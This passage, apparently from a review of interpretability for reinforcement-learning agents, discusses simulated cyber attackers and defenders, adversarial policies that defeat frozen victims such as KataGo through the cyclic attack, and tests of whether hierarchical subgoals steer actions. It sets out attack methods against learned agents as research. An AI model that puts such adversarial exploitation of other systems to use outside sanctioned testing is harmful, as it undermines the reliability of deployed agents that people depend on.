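Goel and colleagues use these priorities to identify the moments from which the attacker learned most. In the two smaller networks, the priorities soon settled on a small set of situations. In the 500-node network, they spiked repeatedly between about 9,000 and 18,000 training batches. In the paper's first version, Goel and colleagues suggested that such spikes might mean the attacker had discovered how to reuse credentials or move to new machines, and they recommended using the spikes to decide when to test decoys.

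The revised version adds a comparison that weakens this reading. In the 100- and 500-node networks, attackers with prioritised replay learned less steadily and ended with lower rewards than attackers with standard replay. Goel and colleagues now think that many high-priority experiences late in training came from short-lived, unstable behaviour, and that replaying them added noise. They still suggest that spikes can mark a shift in the attacker's approach, but a spike could also come from an experience that no longer matters.

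The drop in performance is a useful negative result, since developers often add prioritised replay hoping to speed up learning. The explanation is less certain. Goel and colleagues point to TD errors that stayed high for longer under prioritised replay. If they averaged the errors over the replayed experiences, prioritised replay would raise that average simply by replaying the experiences with the largest errors. Measuring both attackers on the same fixed set of experiences would avoid this problem. The comparison also used conventional settings, so weaker prioritisation might have reduced performance less.

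### A collapse that came before the fall in reward

The framework's most useful finding comes from a PPO attacker in the 500-node network. Goel and colleagues tracked its policy entropy and its logit margin, the gap between the two highest raw scores that the policy converts into probabilities. At a margin of 0, the two leading actions are equally likely, and at a margin of 5, the first is about 148 times as likely as the second. The chains have 15 kinds of action. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the rest are equally likely, entropy is about 3% of its maximum.

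For the first 18 episodes, entropy stayed high, the margin stayed near zero and reward improved. Between episodes 19 and 25, entropy dropped towards zero and the margin rose sharply while reward kept improving. Reward then became unstable, fell and did not recover. The attacker's dominant action, the one with the highest average probability in an episode, varied a great deal until about episode 18. It was then one kind of network connection until episode 27, and another from episode 28 until the run ended at episode 50. In this flat counterpart of option collapse, the attacker relied almost entirely on one primitive action.

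This early warning is easier to defend than the framework's claims about strategy, because it doesn't depend on interpreting the attacker's goals. Judged by reward alone, the run looked healthy at episode 25, but a developer who also monitored entropy could have stopped it there and saved half the training.

It is unclear how reliable the warning is, because the evidence comes from one run. Entropy also falls in successful runs, so a developer who stopped training at every sharp fall would stop some successful runs too. The dominant action helps separate the two cases, because a competent attacker should need different actions at different points along the chain. Measuring how often the combined signal gives a false alarm would take many runs, including successful ones.

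Goel and colleagues also claim that the collapse inside the policy caused the fall in reward. This is plausible, because an attacker that keeps making the same kind of connection will soon stop advancing, but the order of events doesn't establish it. A third factor, such as badly wrong value estimates, could have made the policy overconfident first and reduced its reward later. A developer could test the claim by restarting the run from episode 18 with a stronger incentive to explore and checking whether reward still fell.

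### Who could use the explanations

Goel and colleagues compared their framework with SHAP, LIME and CODEX. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a single decision, while CODEX groups episodes by patterns in these contributions. Goel and colleagues rated their own framework highest for diagnosis, but they treated its output as the ground truth for interpreting the others. Their criteria also included detecting phase changes and instability during training, which SHAP and LIME aren't designed to do. They acknowledge that the methods address different questions, so the ratings are better read as describing what each method covers.

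Goel and colleagues report no tests of the framework with developers or security analysts, and leave such studies to future work. Developers are its most plausible users, because they have access to Q-values, TD errors and entropy, which a defender facing a live attacker lacks. Goel and colleagues suggest that defenders could still use the signals to plan simulated exercises. But a spike after 9,000 batches marks a point in the attacker's training and does not show when during an attack a decoy would help.

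*Explainable reinforcement learning* has had limited use in cyber defence, according to *DeepXplain* (2026), and current systems often remain hard to validate. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses interpretability signals not only for monitoring but also to influence what the agents learn and whether an action may go ahead. Blocking a bad action could prevent damage, but training on the signals encourages the agents to produce good ones, which makes the signals weaker as an independent check.

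### Judging actions by what they change

An agent's preference for an action doesn't show that the action achieves anything. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined this directly for two learned defenders from the CAGE Challenge 2 competition, Cardiffuni, which finished first, and Mindrake, which finished third. Each played 9,000 episodes against three scripted attackers: one that did nothing, one that knew the network's layout and one that had to explore it.

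The researchers recorded the true state of each of 12 machines before every move by the defender. They could attribute each change to one side when the attacker and defender acted on different machines in the same step, but not always when both acted on the same machine.

Cardiffuni narrowly beat Mindrake, another defender, against both active attackers. Mindrake relied on decoy services, whereas about 56% of Cardiffuni's actions tried to remove an intruder. Removal works only if the intruder has ordinary user access to the machine, and only about one in 215 of Cardiffuni's removal attempts (0.26% of all its actions) met that condition. An analyst who counted actions would probably say that Cardiffuni's strategy was to evict intruders, even though almost none of these attempts could have worked.

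Cardiffuni could waste so many moves and still win because removal carried no penalty. Restoring a machine was penalised, yet 65% to 70% of the defenders' restorations were on machines where removal would have worked just as well. The attackers also wasted moves, with some 40% to 45% of their attempts to gain higher privileges made on machines where they already had them.

Other actions clearly worked. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the attempts that would have immediately given the attacker privileged access, and both defenders usually cleared an intrusion within one or two steps. The audit uses information the defenders lacked, so some of the ineffective actions may have been sensible precautions. It also starts after training, so it can't show how a habit developed. But it would complement Goel and colleagues' averages well, since it could show how often the probe the 500-node attacker used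 most revealed anything new.

### A defender with a strategic layer

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a defender, built for the same competition, that has an actual strategic layer. A controller classifies the attacker as either the one with knowledge of the layout or the one that explores, then hands control to a specialist trained against that attacker. Each classification is either right or wrong, so the researchers could measure the controller's accuracy.

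The researchers first drew diagrams of each attacker's opening moves. The informed attacker went deep into the network at once, while the exploring one scanned widely. From this they wrote a rule that identifies the attacker as the explorer if it scans two different machines within the first four steps. They also trained a bandit controller, which keeps a separate tally of successful guesses for each four-step sequence it has seen. The rule and the bandit controller each choose once per episode, at step four. The researchers compared them with a controller from earlier work, which had been trained by reinforcement learning and could choose again at every step.

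| Controller | Correct when the attacker knew the layout | Correct when the attacker explored |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier learned controller, first 4 steps | 76.8% | 0% |
| Earlier learned controller, all 100 steps | 30.3% | 42.9% |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 100% |
| Bandit | 100% | 100% |

The choice of specialist can make a large difference. Over 100 steps against the explorer, the specialist trained for it scored −17.7 on average, where 0 is the best possible score, while one trained for the informed attacker scored −269.6. When the researchers gave the different controllers the same two specialists, the learned controller scored −21.2 against the explorer and the hand-written rule scored −17.3. Against the informed attacker, both scored about −13.1. The learned controller usually misidentified the attacker but defended nearly as well as the rule, probably because it could change its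 choice and used the right specialist often enough. A strategic layer can therefore produce good play even when its choices don't reliably identify the opponent.

The hand-written rule is readable and accurate because its designers had watched both attackers in advance. It has no label for a third kind of attacker, and the specialists generally did worse against the attacker they had not trained on.

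Foley and colleagues also examined the specialists by withholding parts of what they observed. Without information about which machines the attacker could access, the score of the specialist for the exploring attacker fell from about −18 to −781. Without information about scans, it fell to −45. SHAP also ranked access above scans. Foley and colleagues infer that the specialists are aware that they need to remove attackers from machines. The results show that the specialists depend heavily on information about access, which is reassuring because they could have been earning reward in some unintended way. But a learned reflex to act on any machine marked as compromised would depend on the same information. Withholding it also gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could account for part of the drop.

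## Adversaries that win by confusing their opponent

Foley and colleagues' defenders did much worse when the researchers hid part of the defenders' observations, but some agents do better when they see less, because their opponent wins by affecting what they see. Such an opponent follows an adversarial policy, which is trained to make a particular agent perform badly. These policies are hard to describe in terms of strategy and tactics, because an adversary can win reliably while appearing to have no plan.

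### Training against a frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced this setting in *Adversarial Policies*. An attacker trains one agent, the adversary, against a victim agent whose policy is fixed. The adversary acts as an ordinary player and can't alter the victim's observations directly, and the attacker can't read the victim's weights. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it.

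Freezing the victim turns a game for two into a problem for one. Suppose T(s, a_α, a_ν) gives the probabilities of the next situation when the adversary takes action a_α and the victim takes a_ν. The adversary then faces

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

where π_ν is the victim's policy. For the adversary, the victim is part of the environment, like the ball or the ground. Training exploits whatever in that environment leads to reward, including any habit that makes the victim fall over.

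### Robots that win without standing up

Gleave and colleagues took their victims from a published set of simulated robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of its games, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain this result, since a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shoot-out, however, opponents that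 behaved in these two ways won 30% to 50% of the time, so part of the adversary's success there may need no special explanation.

The researchers tested whether the adversary was winning through what the runner saw by replacing the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game. This raised the ordinary blocker's share of wins to 78%, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The adversary's policy was the same in both tests and it could still have got in the runner's way, so the sight of its body must have made the runner fall. An ideal decision-maker should never do worse by seeing more, because it can ignore information it doesn't need.

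Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations of the victims' networks, which are the numbers that their internal units produce. They fitted a statistical model to the activations recorded against an ordinary opponent, then measured how likely the activations recorded against other opponents were under that model. Those recorded against the adversary were the least likely, but those recorded against a randomly moving opponent were only slightly more likely, even though that opponent hardly ever beat the runner. The analysis shows that the adversary puts the victim's network in an unusual state, but not which feature of that state makes it fail.

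In a sumo game, a player that falls loses at once, so the adversary couldn't lie down. It knelt in the centre of the ring instead, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. When four-legged robots played the same game, the adversary won much less often. Gleave and colleagues connect this to the victim's observations, because the adversary's joints account for 15 of the victim's inputs in the four-legged version and 24 in the humanoid version. The four-legged bodies may also be harder to topple.

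A person can state the kneeling adversary's strategy, which is to take up a stable position and let the opponent attack. Gleave and colleagues call it "more high-level" than the others. The fallen blocker is harder to describe. "Lie on the ground in a certain posture" is accurate, but it gives no purpose and would suggest to most readers that the blocker had given up. For the blocker, a strategic layer would hold the same value throughout the game, and the tactical layer would contain all the detail as a list of joint movements.

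### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The robots were not very good at their games, so perhaps only weak players are this easy to confuse. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go players take turns placing stones and capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human.

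Their adversary learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies. The first version learned to trick KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This version won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. This confirmed that passing had caused KataGo's losses, much as the masking test had confirmed the role of the runner's observations.

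Training a new adversary against the protected KataGo produced the cyclic attack. A Go expert on the team described it as a plan:

1. Build a small group of stones and lure KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture of the ring certain before KataGo defends it.

The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board throughout for the capture to decide the game. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

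The adversary is a poor Go player. It lost to a novice on the research team, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at a disadvantage against humans because it predicted their moves with KataGo's network, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

In this case the adversary's strategy can clearly be described, because an expert studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. The trained adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, which it had not trained against. The strategy therefore seems to carry over to new victims better than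 the adversary's own moves do, as one would expect if strategy and tactics are separate. However, the expert is also a far better Go player than the adversary and could adapt to his opponent, which may explain part of the difference.

The adversary also lost some games because its tactics failed, even though its strategy was sound. In all ten lost games that the expert examined, it had built the ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four of them, it could have captured the ring but let it escape, partly because it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search.

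Early in training, the adversary beat an old version of KataGo, but the expert could find no consistent strategy in its wins. After about 220 million training steps it was trapping large groups of various shapes, and from about 270 million it mostly used rings. Over the same period, it won less often against the old version. The expert thinks the old version hadn't learned to recognise the trap but made many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save it.

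The plan fails against a competent human player, who would capture the small inner group or otherwise rescue the ring. KataGo usually gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. To isolate the fault, Wang and colleagues prepared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, which broke the ring but didn't change the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. A few channels in the 26th layer of the network responded strongly to the change, though the researchers suspect that the root cause lies in an earlier layer. More search helps, but in five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

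### New attacks on defended programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, to see whether the network design was at fault.

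Every defended program lost to adversaries that trained against it. The first row of the table comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. The last column also counts the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
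|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
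| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the vision transformer had trained only briefly. The defences did help, though protection against one attack gave little protection against the next. The attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and each round of defence produced a KataGo that beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The nine rounds of defence also took only about one eighteenth of the computation that the nine rounds of attack did.

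To a person, most of these attacks are the same. The inner group changes in size and shape from round to round, but anyone who can beat one version would almost certainly beat them all. The defended programs didn't generalise in this way. The number of strategies therefore depends on the defender. A Go player would find one cyclic strategy in the nine rounds, while KataGo had to learn a defence to each variant.

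The gift attack is the exception. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that the adversary uses the delay to bring a lost group back to life. A person can state this plan, but half of it is a blunder by KataGo that no sensible player would make. A plan that people can state may also be hard to follow. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo as hard for people to learn because it requires more precision as the program searches more.

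Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, a 2024 program that mixes the two network designs. It resisted cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable. Later research has looked beyond Go. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines large language models with a method for identifying critical states. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises an earlier attack in which one member of a cooperating team worked against the rest. The earlier work did not establish whether such a team fails because the adversary misleads its teammates or because the team is one member short. Replacing the adversary with an idle agent would help to separate the two explanations, much as the lifeless blocker did in the robot game.

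### Whether the description has to include the victim

A two-level account of an adversary gives the probability of each strategy and of each action under that strategy. Even if all these probabilities are correct, they may not explain why the adversary wins, because the explanation lies in T_α, which contains the victim's policy. The fallen blocker followed the same policy against both runners, yet it usually beat the one that could see it and almost never beat the one that could not. Nobody could predict that difference from a description of the blocker alone, even one with more than two levels.

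All competitive strategies depend on the opponent to some extent. In Running With Scissors, collecting paper is a good idea only against someone who is collecting rock. An analyst who knows the opponent's choice and the rule that paper beats rock can work out why the strategy succeeds. But knowing the rules of Go isn't enough to explain why a ring of stones should defeat a superhuman player, because the explanation also depends on a fault in the victim. A defender who wants to stop the attack has to take this fault into account, though an analyst who only wants to predict the adversary's next move may be able to ignore it. Someone who watched the fallen blocker might try to teach the runner to step over it, when hiding the blocker's position from the runner would have been enough.

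One reply is to keep the two layers and define the latent strategy variable z relative to the victim. OPRE already does something similar, since its options are responses to kinds of opponent. For an adversarial policy, z could represent the mistake the adversary is steering the victim towards. The blocker's strategy would then be "unbalance the runner by posture", and its movements would serve that purpose.

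Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary. This cut the adversary's wins from 87% to around 10%, but a runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. New adversaries then beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first had beaten the original. They also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner. A model of the blocker's movements, such as MOHBA might learn from recordings, could easily put both kinds of adversary in one cluster. Defining z by the victim's mistake would separate them. Masking the adversary from the runner's view could check the labels, because an adversary that relies on tripping should still win.

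In Go, an analyst could locate the mistake by comparing the victim's predicted chance of winning with its results. After its last move against the passing attack, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of the games. Finding the point in a game where the estimate becomes this inaccurate would show when the adversary set the trap, even if the position looked harmless.

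This reply requires access to the victim, which defenders normally have for their own systems but an outside analyst with only recordings of the adversary does not. It also ties the meaning of z to one frozen victim, so retraining the victim may change which strategies exist. For the cyclic attacks, a variable based on KataGo's mistakes might have to split what a Go player regards as one strategy. That split would be useful for training a defence but unnecessary for repeating the attack.

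A label such as "KataGo misjudges closed rings" also doesn't explain why KataGo misjudges them. The vision transformer lost too, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that judge positions as it does, and so has little reason to explore the positions it misjudges. If they are right, a full explanation of the attack would also have to cover how the victim trained.

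## Whether the high-level choice controls the actions

The Go expert had to study many games before he could describe the cyclic attack. With a two-level adversary, an analyst can log the subgoals that the planner issues, and can understand the log immediately if a designer wrote the list of subgoals. But the log doesn't show whether the subgoals affected what the executor did. Suppose a planner in Running With Scissors issues "paper" and the player walks to the paper tiles. The executor may be following the subgoal, or it may be responding directly to the missing rocks and would have gone for paper whatever the planner issued.

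A subgoal is readable if a person can tell what it is supposed to mean, and effective if changing it changes what the agent does. A subgoal can have either property without the other. OPRE's options were unlabelled numbers until Vezhnevets and colleagues made the agent use one at a time, but they clearly affected what it collected. One of the simulated attackers in *No One Architecture Fits All* has subgoals in ordinary security vocabulary, but scrambling them had no measurable effect on its actions.

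### Changing the subgoal and watching the actions

In *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Corcoll and Vicente (2020) follow the causation literature in defining an effect as the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. To measure a subgoal's effect, an analyst runs the same agent twice from the same saved situation with the same random numbers, changing only the subgoal. The table lists four ways to do so.

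| Test | What the analyst does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble | Replaces each subgoal with one drawn at random | Some random subgoals match the original by chance |
| Fix | Holds one subgoal for the whole game | The agent may reach situations in which it never had that subgoal during training |
| Swap | Substitutes a particular subgoal, or another planner | Two planners may issue the same subgoals |
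| Remove | Sends a blank, or deletes the planner | A blank may be unlike anything the executor has met |

A blank subgoal isn't necessarily neutral, so removing the subgoal may not be a clean test of whether it controls the actions. Corcoll and Vicente face the same problem in choosing a baseline for judging an agent's actions. An agent that does nothing while an enemy approaches still affects its own survival, so doing nothing can't serve as a baseline with no effect. They instead compare each action's outcome with the most common outcome across all available actions. An analyst can likewise avoid blanks by comparing each subgoal with the average over all subgoals.

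The analyst should record actions as well as scores, because a subgoal can change how an agent acts with little effect on its score. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) describes an agent whose planner generates candidate subgoals and chooses among them by estimated value. When the planner chose at random instead, the agent needed more steps to reach its goals, even where its success rate was comparable.

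Once the two runs diverge, the agent faces different situations in each, which cause some of the later differences in its actions. To isolate the subgoal's direct influence, the analyst has to compare the executor's action probabilities under different subgoals in the same situation. Letting both runs continue measures the subgoal's total effect, which is what a defender usually cares about.

### Measuring the influence in bits

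Conditional mutual information puts a number on the direct influence. It measures how much knowing the subgoal Z reduces uncertainty about the action A, for someone who already knows the situation S:

I(Z; A | S) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_z p(z | s) Σ_a p(a | s, z) log₂ [p(a | s, z) / p(a | s)]

Here p(a | s) is the probability of the action averaged over the subgoals. Suppose a player can step left or right. It steps left with probability 0.9 under "paper" and 0.1 under "scissors", and the two subgoals are equally likely. The average probability of a left step is then 0.5. Under "paper", the inner sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.53. The sum is the same under "scissors", so the subgoal gives about 0.53 bits of information about the action. The maximum with two equally likely subgoals is 1 bit, which this player would reach by always stepping one way under "paper" and the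 other way under "scissors".

| Probability of a left step under "paper" | Under "scissors" | Information carried by the subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.12 bits |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.007 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |

In the last row, the executor acts very consistently, but it does the same thing under both subgoals, so the subgoal carries no information.

Calculating the measure from ordinary play can give a result that is too low or too high. If the planner issues "paper" 99% of the time in this situation, the figure drops from 0.53 to about 0.02 bits, and it would be zero if the planner always issued "paper", although the executor responds to the two subgoals exactly as before. The result can be too high when the executor has a memory. If both levels react to a rock tile that the player passed ten steps ago, and the analyst's description of the situation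 leaves that tile out, the subgoal will seem to carry information that the executor got from its own memory. Drawing the subgoals at random, independently of everything the agent has seen, solves both problems.

The figure also applies to a single step, and small influences can add up. In the third row of the table, the subgoal hardly affects any one step, but over 200 such choices, someone who counted the left steps could identify the subgoal about 92% of the time. A low figure per step is therefore weak evidence that a long-lasting subgoal is ineffective, though a figure of exactly zero in every situation would prove it.

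The measure also does not show whether the executor's actions match the label. An executor that walked to scissors when given "paper", and to paper when given "scissors", would get the same score as one that walked to the item named.

### Attackers with planners in three simulated networks

*No One Architecture Fits All* includes a rare subgoal test on a simulated attacker, as part of a larger comparison. The researchers built two kinds of two-level attacker. In one, the planner and executor are both policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the other, both are large language models with no training on the task. In both kinds, the planner's subgoal consists of a tactic, a target zone and a level of risk.

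Of the three learned attackers, one issued a new subgoal every ten steps, one could also replan early in response to the defender, and one learned when to replan. The other three attackers used different language models and replanned every ten steps. All six faced trained defenders that no longer learned, in three settings: CAGE-4, a network divided into security zones, and two networks in a simulator called Cyberwheel, with 100 and 1,010 machines. The researchers ran each of the 18 combinations of attacker and setting for 200 episodes. An attack counted as a success if it disrupted at least one machine.

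The first figure in each cell of the table is the percentage of episodes in which the attacker gained privileged access to a machine, and the second is the percentage in which it succeeded.

| Attacker | CAGE-4 | Cyberwheel, 100 machines | Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, replans every 10 steps | 76.5 / 68.5 | 89.0 / 81.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 |
| Learned, can replan early | 81.0 / 72.0 | 65.5 / 62.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
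| Learned, learns when to replan | 81.5 / 78.5 | 60.0 / 51.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| gpt-oss | 100.0 / 2.0 | 55.0 / 33.5 | 44.5 / 19.5 |
| Foundation-Sec | 96.0 / 18.0 | 85.0 / 50.5 | 91.0 / 55.0 |
| DeepHat | 20.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The best learned attacker beat the best language model by 78.5% to 18.0% in CAGE-4 and by 81.0% to 50.5% in the smaller Cyberwheel network. In the larger Cyberwheel network, no learned attacker succeeded, while Foundation-Sec, a language model specialised in security, succeeded in 55.0% of episodes. Testing in only one of these settings would have given a clear but misleading answer about which design is stronger. The larger network also blocks movement between its subnetworks, so its size may not be the reason for the reversal.

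The researchers then scrambled the learned attacker's subgoals in CAGE-4. The executor took each action exactly as many times as it did without scrambling. They conclude that the executor's behaviour doesn't depend on the planner in this setting.

This finding changes how to interpret the CAGE-4 column, where the learned attackers' success rises from 68.5% to 72.0% to 78.5% as the timing of the subgoals becomes more flexible. The researchers trained a separate planner and executor for each version, and they attribute the differences to the executors rather than to better-timed plans. In the smaller Cyberwheel network, the three versions rank in the reverse order.

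The way the learned attackers were rewarded may explain why the planner was idle. In CAGE-4, the executor earned reward for the damage in its own part of the network, and nothing for carrying out the subgoal. It could therefore learn a good routine without using the planner's subgoals. Under Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, it would have earned reward only by carrying them out.

In Cyberwheel, the incentives could even lead the planner to follow the executor. The executor earned reward for each successful action, again regardless of the subgoal, while the planner earned ten times as much when the executor made progress in the subnetwork the planner had selected. The planner could earn that reward by learning to predict where the executor would go anyway. Its log would then match the attacker's behaviour very well, even though the planner wasn't controlling that behaviour. The researchers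 didn't scramble subgoals in Cyberwheel, so it is unknown whether this happened.

The test also covers only a learned attacker in one of the three settings and none of the language models, whose executors might depend heavily on a subgoal. The paper describes the test in a single paragraph and doesn't report the number of episodes or the method of scrambling. The action counts also don't show order, so the executor could have taken the same actions in a different sequence. That is unlikely, because one different action would usually change what the attacker saw next and therefore what it did.

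The researchers' analysis of where attacks fail counts only what the attackers achieved, so it does not depend on the planner. All 18 configurations compromised at least one machine in every episode but differed in the later stages. In the largest network, the learned attackers discovered between 21 and 50 machines per episode on average but almost never gained privileged access. The network allowed such access, since Foundation-Sec gained it in 91% of episodes. In CAGE-4, gpt-oss gained privileged access in every episode but caused disruption in only 2% of them. A defender can act on these results, for instance by concentrating detection on the stages after the first compromise, without knowing what role any planner played. However, the results don't support a claim that the CAGE-4 attacker "was pursuing" the tactic in its log.

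### How a hierarchy can help without steering

Layered agents often learn better than flat ones for reasons that have little to do with their plans, so developers may keep a planner that does nothing. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for those reasons in four tasks where a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze or push blocks. Layered agents did well, while flat agents made almost no progress. In the best layered agent, the planner chose a target position every ten steps and the executor earned reward for getting close to it.

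Subgoals might make it easier to learn from a given set of experiences, or they might lead the robot to more useful experiences. To tell these apart, the researchers trained a flat agent alongside the layered one and took 30% of its training data from the layered agent's experience. With rewards added up over several steps, the flat agent performed about as well as the layered one, apart from a slight drop in the simplest maze. Most of the benefit of subgoals therefore came from exploration.

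Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. In one method, they trained five flat agents on the task's reward and picked one at random every few steps to control the robot. This matched the layered agents in all but one of the tasks. The high-level choice is random, so it involves no plan, but it still kept the robot moving in one way for long enough to make progress. If a layered attacker outperforms a flat one, its planner may have helped only by making the attacker stick with one behaviour for longer.

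These results show that better performance isn't evidence of useful planning. The robot's executor probably still followed its subgoals, since it earned reward for reaching them. Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tested. They also found that separate networks for the two levels worked better than a single shared one, so the division itself had some value.

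Zhou and Kao (2025) point out in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* that exploration can't be the whole explanation, because layered agents also do better when they learn only from a fixed set of recordings, without exploring. They studied HIQL, a leading method of this kind, and traced its advantage to the shorter distances its executor handles. Suppose reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. When the goal is 10 steps away, moving one step closer raises the value by about 0.009. When it is 500 steps away, the gain is about 0.00007, which small errors in the estimates can easily exceed. Recordings are also more likely to contain a good route to a nearby goal than to a distant one.

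These are advantages for training, so Zhou and Kao designed SAW, a method that uses subgoals only during training. It first trains a policy to reach nearby subgoals. A flat policy then learns to imitate the first, giving more weight to subgoals that lead towards the final goal. The finished agent receives only the final goal and has no planner.

SAW had a higher success rate than HIQL on 14 of 20 sets of recordings and was never more than three percentage points behind. In the largest maze with a humanoid robot, SAW succeeded 35% of the time and HIQL 12%. On one block-moving task, SAW's lead depended partly on different settings for learning values. An analyst watching the SAW agent cross a maze from one junction to the next could easily list subgoals, although nothing issued any while the agent was moving.

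### Agents that do depend on the upper level

Some layered agents, including HIQL, clearly follow their planners. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines why HIQL fails on long tasks. The researchers kept the executor but replaced the planner with an oracle that always supplied a good subgoal within reach. The executor then performed well, so they attribute most of the failures to the original planner's inaccurate subgoals. Since only the subgoals had changed, they must have been steering the agent, even though SAW's success shows that a flat agent can learn to do as well without them.

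Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, argue that a separate executor will pursue even a mistaken subgoal because it no longer takes the final goal into account. In their design, a single network produces a series of subgoals, starting with the most distant, and then the action, with the final goal available at every stage. This should help the agent recover from a bad subgoal. But the agent can recover only by departing from that subgoal, so the same feature would make its subgoals a less reliable guide to its actions.

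The effect of removing part of an agent depends on which part makes the choice. Ye and Yang (2021), in *Hierarchical and Partially Observable Goal-driven Policy Learning with Goals Relational Graph*, trained an agent to find a target in a grid world while seeing only the squares around it. The agent builds a graph of which objects tend to be near which others. Its upper network uses the graph to choose a visible object as a subgoal, and its lower network moves the agent there. On maps it had not seen, the agent found its target 74% of the time. When the researchers removed the upper network's information about how each candidate subgoal related to the target, success fell to 40%. When they removed the upper network entirely and used the graph to choose subgoals, success was still 66%.

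The first test shows that the quality of the high-level choice mattered a great deal. The second test, taken alone, could suggest that the strategic layer hardly mattered, because it moved the high-level choice to the graph instead of removing it.

For learned network defenders, the best available evidence comes from *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*. The defender's planner chooses which subnetwork to protect for five steps at a time. The researchers tried six language models as the planner, each with the same trained executor and random seed. They didn't scramble the planner's choices, hold them fixed or remove them.

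On the smallest network, with 15 machines, the attacker reached its final aim in 0.25% of steps when the defender's planner was Foundation-Sec and in 16.45% when it was Llama-3.3-70B. The executor always took the action it rated highest, so the gap must come from the subgoals. This is a strong sign that the subgoals were effective in that defender, though each combination ran for only 20 episodes.

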